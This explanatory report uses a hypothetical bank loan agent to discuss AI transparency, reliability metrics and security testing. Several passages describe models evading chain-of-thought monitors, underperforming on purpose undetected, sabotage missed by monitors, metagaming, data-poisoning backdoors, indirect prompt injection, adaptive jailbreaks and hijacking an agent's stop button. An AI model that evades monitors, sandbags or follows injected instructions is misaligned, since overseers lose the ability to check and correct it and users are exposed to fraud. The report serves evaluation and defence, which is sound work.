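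The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current models. The experiment is still useful because it showed that a model can write pages of sensible reasoning and omit what decided the answer.

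Later researchers have had to define more carefully what counts as an admission. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three AI judges read each chain of thought and decided whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the model gave it as a reason for its answer. The judges had to answer no if the model mentioned the hint only to dismiss it or to verify it independently.

This rule catches a model that presents a hinted answer as its own work. It could also penalise a model that checked the hint and agreed with it. The judges saw only the first 4,000 characters of each chain of thought, so they would have missed any later acknowledgement of the hint and recorded that there was none. Faithfulness rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

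The bank can run the same kind of experiment on its letters. Suppose it takes 1,000 old applications, changes only the postcode and runs them again. The decision changes in 80 cases, and in 6 of these the letter mentions where the applicant lives. The letters would then be faithful about postcodes in 7.5% of those 80 cases. The bank should also rerun the unaltered applications, because a language model can give different answers to the same input, so some of the 80 changes may be due to chance. The experiment would still cover only postcodes, and nobody can test every possible influence this way.

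### Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

Written reasoning is used to explain answers, but developers also run monitoring programs that read it for signs that an agent is about to misbehave. Much of what Wijk and colleagues learned about the motives behind the Hugging Face attack came from agents that wrote down what they were doing and why.

In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers signed a paper that described monitoring models' chains of thought as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI later reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model that can't control what it writes there will have difficulty hiding anything.

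GPT-6 Astra weakened that reassurance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, better at controlling its own chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. OpenAI confusingly calls this property "controllability". The term refers to the model's control over its own reasoning, and a higher figure makes human control harder.

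*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a passage from OpenAI's system card about testing monitoring under two conditions. In one, the testers did nothing to affect the signals monitors receive. In the other, they pushed Astra to evade the monitors. Under that pressure, Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

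OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, so these results don't show that it hides things in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that the model was concealing messages in innocent-looking text, and therefore thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because a model has to write down the steps of a hard problem to solve it.

That is only modest reassurance for a bank. A model working out how to break into a company needs many steps, some of which will probably appear in the text. But it can mark down an applicant because of her postcode without any such steps, so the text may not reveal it.

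Some safety measurements also depend on how much a model writes down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", which means reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored instead of doing the task. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the section to stress that it measures only metagaming that appears in the chain of thought. If a model writes down less of this reasoning, the count falls even if the grader influences its behavior as much as before.

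Model design may make this worse. Astra reportedly uses a looped architecture, which passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. This lets a model do more work without putting it into text. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. OpenAI has an interest in looking safe, so its admission that monitoring got harder deserves more weight than a reassurance would.

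### Reading the model itself

Interpretability researchers try to study a model's internal activations rather than rely on the explanations it generates. They can find patterns of activity that correlate with a particular concept, strengthen or suppress them, and see whether the output changes. If it does, they have evidence that the patterns help cause the output, which a Shapley value alone doesn't provide.

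Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model's explanation was that it had carried the one, the method taught in school. The answer was right and the explanation was clear, but it didn't describe the calculation the model had performed.

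In the same study, the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it covered only some of what was going on. The study dates from early 2025, and newer tools may do better. But in September 2026 OpenAI still wrote of the importance of "developing" ways to audit models beyond their chains of thought, which suggests it doesn't yet have a replacement it trusts.

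An interpretability researcher might find a pattern inside the loan agent's model that tracks an applicant's nationality. If suppressing that pattern changed the scores, the bank would have a serious problem that no letter had revealed. If she found no such pattern, the bank could be only slightly reassured, because the model might represent nationality in a way her tools don't detect.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

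Companies often cite security as a reason not to disclose information. They are sometimes right, depending on what an attacker could do with each piece of it. A notice that a bank uses an AI agent to score loan applications is of almost no use to an attacker. The exact formula and cut-off are more useful, since an applicant could move a debt into her partner's name for a week to raise her score. If the bank published the rules that trigger an automatic halt, a thief could keep his changes just small enough to avoid triggering one.

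One counterfactual letter is harmless, but someone who sent in thousands of fake applications could use the replies to work out where the cut-off lies. The bank can deal with this by limiting how often a person can apply, without denying everyone an explanation.

Brundage and colleagues argue that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them anyway. They want independent assessors to see these details in confidence. The EU court gave a similar answer on trade secrets, for a similar reason: a company that decides alone what is too sensitive to publish will be tempted to withhold information that is merely embarrassing.

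Disclosure can also improve security. Anthropic publishes reports on misuse of its models, partly so that governments, security teams and rival developers can spot similar threats. Allison-Hope and Wallace mention one case from September 2026, a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Defenders who had never heard of the scheme probably learn more from such reports than attackers do.

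### Open and closed weights

The biggest disclosure a developer can make is to publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can then download the model, run it and study it. The bank could run a fixed copy on its own computers, so nobody could change the model overnight. An assessor could look for the nationality pattern without asking the developer's permission.

Open weights also help when a closed model's safeguards hinder a task. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the July break-in because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia (2026).

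A model's weights are a long list of numbers, and publishing them reveals little about how a company made the model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 points and Alibaba 26, although both release their weights. Open developers score higher on average than closed ones, largely because IBM and AI21 Labs score well.

A few developers publish far more. In September 2026, a university in Abu Dhabi released the weights, code, training data and methods for K2 Horizon, a family of six models, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). Researchers can use these to investigate both whether a bias exists and where it came from.

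The drawback of open weights is that nobody can recall them after release. If a researcher discovers that a model helps people break into banks, the developer can publish a safer version, but every existing copy of the old one will keep working. With a closed model, the developer can quickly fix the fault for all customers or withdraw the model, but outsiders mostly have to trust the developer's account of what was wrong and whether the fix worked.

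The risk of open inspection depends on what the model can do. For a small model that scores loan applications, the benefits probably outweigh the risk, since a stranger with a copy can't do much harm. For a model like Astra, which OpenAI says can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, publishing the weights would be an irreversible mistake. It makes more sense to keep those weights closed and let outside assessors examine them in confidence.

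## How are reliability and robustness measured?

Suppose a bank claims that its AI loan agent's decisions match the written credit policy in at least 98% of cases. That figure means little until the bank defines a mismatch and specifies which applications the claim covers. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that any claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence.

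### Failures, conditions and rates

A failure is an event that the bank has agreed in advance to count against the system. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals are obvious candidates. Pan and colleagues also count unacceptable processes, so the agent fails if it correctly refuses an applicant after opening a file it had no permission to read. They treat it as reliable behaviour when the agent passes a case to an officer because a tax return is missing. This is sensible, but an agent that handed every case to an officer would never fail, so the bank should also report how many cases the agent hands over.

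An operating condition is a circumstance in which the claim is supposed to hold. For the loan agent, the conditions might be that applications are complete and come from the bank's home region, and that the agent uses the current version of the rented model.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use in which failures could have happened. Suppose the loan agent fails 20 times in a 30-day month. If it handles 1,000 applications a day, it fails once per 1,500 applications. If it takes 2 actions a second, it also fails once per 259,200 actions. Both rates are correct, but the bank would presumably prefer to publish the rate per action because it makes the agent look more reliable.

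Pan and colleagues use records from self-driving car tests in California to show how much the distance driven matters when comparing reliability. Companies had to report each disengagement, which is when a car leaves autonomous mode during a test. The records cover 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies rank differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile.

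The same records show that an apparent trend can mislead. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the monthly numbers varied more than the simplest statistical model allows. After correcting for this, Pan and colleagues couldn't distinguish the trend from no change. A bank's failures would probably cluster too, since one bad software update can produce forty wrong letters in an afternoon.

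### What a clean test record shows

Suppose an assessor tests the agent on n applications and sees no failures. Call the true failure rate p. If the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor looks for the highest p at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The bound is therefore close to 3/n.

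| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

So 300 tests without a failure support only the claim that the agent fails less than about 1% of the time. At 1,000 applications a day, that could still mean ten failures daily. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 tests can't show that. The twenty presses of the stop button support only a failure rate below about one in seven.

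The 95% describes the method rather than this particular agent. An assessor who always used this rule would set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. To claim a 95% probability that this agent's rate is below 1%, she would also need a view of how likely different rates were before the test.

One failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%. To support its claim of 98 cases out of 100, the bank needs 149 tests with no failures, 236 with at most one, or 313 with at most two. It has to choose one of these plans before it starts. If it plans 149 tests, sees a failure and then keeps testing until the results support the claim, it has more than a 5% chance of passing an agent that doesn't meet the claim.

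The tests also have to be independent. If the assessor wrote 30 applications and made ten lightly edited copies of each, she effectively has closer to 30 tests than 300, and the bound is nearer 9.5%. The bound also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the test as at work, which is doubtful if the model can recognise a test.

### How errors compound

An agent may do well at each step and still fail at most tasks. Suppose a loan application takes 20 steps, from reading the payslip to sending the letter, and each step succeeds 95% of the time. If any failed step ruins the application, the agent gets through all 20 with probability:

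0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To complete 95% of applications, it would need to succeed at about 99.7% of its steps.

This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that nobody corrects mistakes. In practice, a confusing application is likely to cause errors at several steps, so the errors are concentrated in fewer applications and more than 36% are processed correctly.

Assuming independence is more dangerous when the bank relies on one agent to check another. Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same model often fail together, and they warn against multiplying reliabilities without evidence of independence. If each agent misses 5% of errors, multiplying gives 0.25% that get past both, but if they miss exactly the same errors, 5% get through.

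If the agent catches and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, its effective success rate rises from 95% to 99% per step, and to about 82% over 20 steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that models could complete longer tasks mainly because they had become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, but the loan agent can't call back a letter that has reached the customer.

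### Time horizons and the choice of success rate

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expresses what AI agents can do as a time horizon. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length, meaning the time a skilled person needs. The 50% horizon is the length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent can work alone.

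The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, which requires success four times in five instead of one time in two. In December 2025, using an earlier set of tasks, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about 90% shorter. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that 80% horizons are much shorter than 50% horizons but improve at a similar rate.

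A bank would want a success rate above 80%. On this kind of curve, the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. The odds are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon, 4 to 1 at 80% and 99 to 1 at 99%. Extending the line through METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds.

The seven-second figure is not a measurement. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could change the result considerably. It expects the true horizons at higher success rates to grow in a similar way. But the calculation shows that a 50% horizon of nearly five hours is of little use to a bank that needs to be right 99 times in 100.

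The newer 50% horizons are longer and less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the task set has few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes David Rein, also of METR, calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

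The tasks had also become too easy. Even after enlarging the set in January, METR (2026) acknowledged that it contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models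 were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, a small change in an agent's success rate can greatly change a time horizon between 2 and 30 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon of 27 minutes is near the top of that range, so it is probably a rough figure too.

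Agents do less well on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. On this evidence, the agents don't quite reach a 50% horizon of two to four hours on OpenAI's own work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the 80% horizon on these tasks also grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

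OpenAI and METR measure different tasks in different ways, so their results don't contradict each other. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while research at a company often depends on earlier work and other people. The kind of task matters as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. None of these figures measures how well the bank's agent can read a tax return.

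### Does the agent fail on the same cases each time?

An agent with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The consistent failures are less of a problem than they seem, because a user who knows which tasks the agent always fails can give them to a person.

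*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of consistency by running each task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task's consistency score is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Two loan agents can both be right 80% of the time but have consistency scores of 1 and 0.36. The first is always right about salaried applicants, who make up 80% of the total, and always wrong about everyone else. The second is right 80% of the time about every applicant. A bank could fix the problem with the first agent by sending everyone without a salary to a loan officer. The second agent could refuse an applicant on Monday and approve the same applicant on Tuesday, and the bank wouldn't know which cases to check.

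Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Even the newest models were only modestly consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The overall reliability score improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy improved much more. This is good evidence that accuracy can improve without a similar improvement in reliability, but the size of the gap is less clear. The customer service results rest on just 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors, and combining the measurements differently could give a different trend.

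The bank would also like the agent's confidence to indicate when it is likely to be wrong. An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. But an agent that reported 90% confidence on every application could be perfectly calibrated and still not help the officers choose which ones to check. To help them, it has to be more confident about its right answers than its wrong ones, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had generally improved in customer service but not on the assistant tasks.

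The overall score excludes safety because an average would hide a rare disaster. In customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A bank should report such errors by size as well as number, since one wrong transfer of 20,000 euros can do more damage than a hundred misspelled names.

### When ordinary conditions change

Robustness tests compare performance before and after a change. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under the changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones and cap the result at 1. If the loan agent matches the credit policy in 98% of clean applications and 95% of badly scanned ones, it scores 0.97. Reports should give the original accuracy alongside the ratio, because an agent that was right half the time in both conditions would score 1.

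In the experiments, each task was reworded in five ways, tools were made to fail with a probability of 20%, and details such as date formats and the names of data fields were changed. Most models coped well with the failing tools and the new formats. They differed much more in how well they handled rewording, which is surprising because a failing tool seems like a bigger problem than a changed word. An assessor of the loan agent should therefore submit the same request as "please raise my limit" and "I need more credit", and compare the results.

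Performance can also fall when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose it matches the policy for 99% of salaried applicants and 90% of freelancers. If 10% of applicants are freelancers, the overall rate is 98.1%, which meets the bank's reliability claim. If a recession raises their share to 50%, the rate falls to 94.5%, below the 95% the bank promised for such conditions.

The bank can do this calculation before any recession if it records results separately for each group. But the calculation can't predict what happens when people within a group change. Freelancers might start sending kinds of documents the agent has never seen, or the credit policy might become a poor guide to who will repay.

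### Guarantees against the worst case

A test on typical input changes can miss a rare change that makes the agent fail, and someone may deliberately search for one. For some AI models, a mathematical certificate can rule out failures from any sufficiently small change. The best-known method is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

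Suppose a small model approves or refuses loans from two numbers, income and debt, both in thousands of euros. Instead of running it once on an application, the bank makes many copies, adds random noise from a normal distribution to the numbers in each, and takes the most common answer. If s is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

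R = (s/2)(F(pA) − F(pB))

F is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If s = 0.5, or 500 euros, and 90% of the noisy copies are approved and 10% are refused, then F(0.9) is about 1.28 and F(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The formula is derived from the worst case. Moving the application by a distance r moves all its noisy copies by the same distance, which is r/s standard deviations. At worst, this lowers F(pA) by r/s and raises F(pB) by the same amount. The answer can change only once F(pA) and F(pB) are equal, which happens when r = R.

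The bank therefore knows that a change of less than 640 euros in income alone, or of up to about 450 euros each in income and debt, can't turn this approval into a refusal. The certified region is a ball around the application because the noise is equally strong in every direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later methods that certify other shapes, and results on the limits of smoothing.

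The certificate covers only the smoothed model, so a bank that runs the original model without noise can't rely on it. It also doesn't establish that the approval was right. The guarantee is probabilistic because the bank has to estimate pA from samples, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out. If the model approves all 300 noisy copies, the zero-failure bound lets the bank be 95% confident that pA is at least 0.99, which gives a radius of about 1.16.

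More noise gives a larger radius only if the model can still recognise its input. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified that the answers for 49% of images were correct and would stay correct under any change of length less than 0.5. A typical ImageNet image in this test has about 150,000 colour values between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.5, which is far smaller than a smudge on a scanned payslip, could alter every value by about a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

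Certificates are among the methods in the international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), covers formal methods, which try to prove a property mathematically and can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. For instance, the bank might try to prove that a small scoring network never lowers an applicant's score because her income rises. If the result is inconclusive, the bank shouldn't count it as a pass. Part 3, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, on statistical methods, had reached the final draft stage by mid-2026.

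### Why language and agents are harder

Randomized smoothing works because a small change to a number has a clear meaning. A researcher can't add 0.64 to the sentence "I have never missed a payment", only to the numbers a model uses to represent its words, and distance between those numbers isn't a reliable measure of difference in meaning. Deleting "never" reverses the meaning of the sentence, and an applicant could reword her whole letter without changing what it says. An attacker can also make large changes, such as adding a whole page of instructions.

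Smoothing also needs a fixed list of possible answers so that it can count which one is most common. This works for "approve" and "refuse" but not for letters, because the agent will rarely write exactly the same letter twice. An agent also acts in several steps, and each action affects what it sees next, so a certificate for its reading of one payslip doesn't cover the credit records it then opens or the letter it writes.

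Recent work on agents mostly offers better measurement rather than proof. Rabanser and colleagues' robustness scores cover only the changes they tested and guarantee nothing about others. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which engineers have long used on machine parts. The tester runs the system far more often than normal, corrupts its inputs or makes its tools fail, and checks whether the system notices the problem, stops and recovers.

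Accelerated tests find rare failures faster, but the bank has to correct the failure rate before publishing it. Suppose the agent fails on 8% of bad scans and 0.5% of good ones. If half the test applications are bad scans, the agent fails 4.25% of the time in the test. If only 2% of real applicants send bad scans, the expected failure rate in use is 0.65%. The correction is simple when the bank knows how common bad scans are, but much harder for attacks, because someone who finds a document that fools the agent can send it as often as they like.

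## How is the security of an AI system tested?

Security tests have to account for people who deliberately look for failures. A fraudster who wants the loan agent to raise his credit limit can send it a document, see what happens, change the document and try again. He needs to succeed only once, so the agent's average failure rate is a poor guide to the bank's risk.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted an average of 99.79% of automated prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker slips into material the model reads. If every try had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be:

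1 − 0.9979ᵏ

That comes to 3% after 15 tries, 50% after 330 and 88% after 1,000. Real tries aren't independent. Resending a document that has already failed may never work, but a fraudster who learns from each refusal will probably do better than the formula predicts. For one set of tests, OpenAI uses a stricter measure, under which the model passes only if it withstands all n attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed that testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks can greatly overstate its security. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it should refuse. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of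 the 12. Two of the defences worked by making the user's real instructions stand out from untrusted text. Attacks from an existing collection succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but a program that kept revising its attacks based on the results succeeded more than 95% of the time.

These rates don't show how often a typical criminal would succeed, because the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which need such defences themselves and have no obvious reason to exaggerate how weak the defences are.

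A success rate therefore means little unless we know how much time, skill and access the attacker had. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who know everything about a model, including its weights, from those who see only the probabilities it assigns to its answers and those who see only the answers. A loan applicant usually sees even less, perhaps one letter a week later. A bank employee or an engineer at the technology company may see much more.

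### Poisoned training data

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants misleading examples in the data a model learns from. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a hidden rule that affects the model only when a particular trigger appears. If the bank tuned its agent on old applications, a dishonest employee with access to the archive might teach it to favour anyone who mentioned a certain firm. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this, since no test application would mention the firm.

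Researchers test for vulnerability to data poisoning by poisoning a copy of the training data and training a model on it. They report how much poisoned data the attack needed, how often the trigger then worked, and whether a defence caught it. AISI concluded from work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in October 2025 that such attacks may be easier than people had believed. Nasr and colleagues write that researchers have also repeatedly broken published defences against poisoning and backdoors.

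Such experiments measure how vulnerable a training method is, but they can't show whether anyone has poisoned a particular model. The bank can check who added which records to its own archive, but it has to rely on the technology company to check the data used to train the rented model.

### Instructions hidden in documents

The loan agent reads whatever applicants upload, so an applicant can try to give it instructions by putting them in a document. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't address the agent directly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest to attack 13 leading models in 41 scenarios.

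Each scenario had an ordinary task for the agent, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a harmful action for the attacker to bring about. In one, the attacker had to get an agent sorting mail to mark an urgent contract deadline as read. In nearly every scenario, the agent's final message to its user also had to show no sign of the attack. A loan officer who read only the agent's summaries would miss such an attack.

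The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so there was no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

The contest was easier than a real attack in one way, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability within a single turn. But the rates seem too low to be an upper bound for skilled attackers, because they average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

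The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing centre since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, took part in the analysis. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A bank with money for only a few tests should therefore start with attacks that have beaten the most robust models.

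The models in that contest are now old, but the organisers have repeated it several times. OpenAI reports a test of Astra on 1,810 attacks from contests in early 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real improvement, but people wrote those attacks months before Astra's release, so the test resembles a fixed list more than an attacker who adapts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week contest that may provide a better test. It pays people to find prompt injections that work against finished agent products.

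OpenAI expects prompt injection to remain a long-term problem and compares it to online scams, which also keep changing. If that is right, the bank should assume that a hidden instruction will occasionally get through, and it should limit what the agent can do in that case. For example, if the agent needs an officer's approval to raise a limit by more than 500 euros, even a persuasive instruction can't make it give a fraudster 20,000 euros at once on its own.

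### The stop button as a target

A fraudster who gained control of the override channel could give the model orders without having to trick it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how close government testers came to doing this with ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its user's behalf.

In July 2025, CAISI's team found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in an OpenAI agent. The team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them impossible to exploit. It then combined these conventional software flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent through the content it read. The combined exploit worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used it to control the computers available to the agent in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws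 within one business day of receiving the report.

If one team had tested only the software and another only the model, both might have concluded that there was nothing serious to fix. The quick repair is reassuring about those two flaws, but it is no evidence against a third. In June 2026, OpenAI had to repair another flaw in its agents. According to SecurityWeek, an outsider could have used it to command an agent with access to services the victim had already authorised. OpenAI repaired it four days after it was disclosed.

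An intruder can therefore also attack each control the bank adds for its officers. The intruder might send false commands, block real ones, or alter the screen so that an officer sees an orderly queue while the agent empties an account. They might even take over the stop button to halt the bank's lending and demand money to restart it.

A bank can reduce the damage from an attack on its AI agent's controls by separating the power to stop the agent from the power to restart it or override its decisions. If one channel can only stop the agent, an intruder who captures it can cause an outage but can't move money. Restarting the agent or overriding its decisions could require two officers on a different system. An assessor should try to send, block and fake commands, first with an applicant's access and then with an ordinary employee's. She should also check whether the officers can regain control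 after an attack succeeds.

### Safeguards against misuse

A technology company has to stop its model from helping people build weapons or break into computers. Testers look for a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that works across many forbidden requests, and report how long the search took. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

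The effort needed to bypass an AI system's safeguards varied widely. For requests about biological misuse, experts bypassed one system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Another system, released six months later, took them over 7 hours and required a new method. The money and work that developers put into safeguards seem to explain such differences better than the model's general ability does. In a separate contest, ability statistically accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models.

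AISI has continued to find ways around AI safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* probably describes the same work. It reports that a universal jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The six hours can't be compared directly with the earlier seven, because safeguards against biological misuse have usually been much stronger than others.

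AISI can also accomplish more in an hour than a criminal can. During its work with OpenAI in 2025, it could read the reasoning of the programs that monitored conversations, use versions of the model without certain guardrails, and keep testing without OpenAI banning its accounts. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user.

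FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures attack effort in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for one model and $278 for another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) identifies them as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests.

Withstanding FAR.AI's selection of common attacks shows only that those attacks didn't work. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests and found ways past Fable 5's refusals, mostly with attacks that adapted to the model's answers. Fixed disguises hardly ever worked. These findings are compatible with FAR.AI's result because the study counted success on single requests in ten categories of harm, which is easier than finding one method that works on many requests.

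A low average rate of harmful answers can also hide a failure that nearly every model shares. Tech against Terrorism, a London group, put 627 requests to 134 models, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). When the user claimed to be a terrorist, fewer than 2% of requests got a usable answer. But across the whole test, all but two of the models gave some help. The group wants governments to back tests like its own, so it has an interest in alarming results.

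The same group found that people could strip the safeguards from leading models within three days, and all 13 stripped models in its test failed. Since a developer can't repair copies of an open model, it can try to remove dangerous material from the training data beforehand, so that stripping the safeguards unlocks less. When AISI tested this method on open models of proteins in October 2026, it found that the method worked but might not last if someone trained the model further.

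### Stolen or altered weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the model without the developer's outer filters and can practise attacks on it in private, as often as they like. According to SecurityWeek, the theft may go unnoticed because the original file is unchanged. An intruder could instead alter the weights, which is easier to detect because the developer can compare the file's digital fingerprint with one stored elsewhere.

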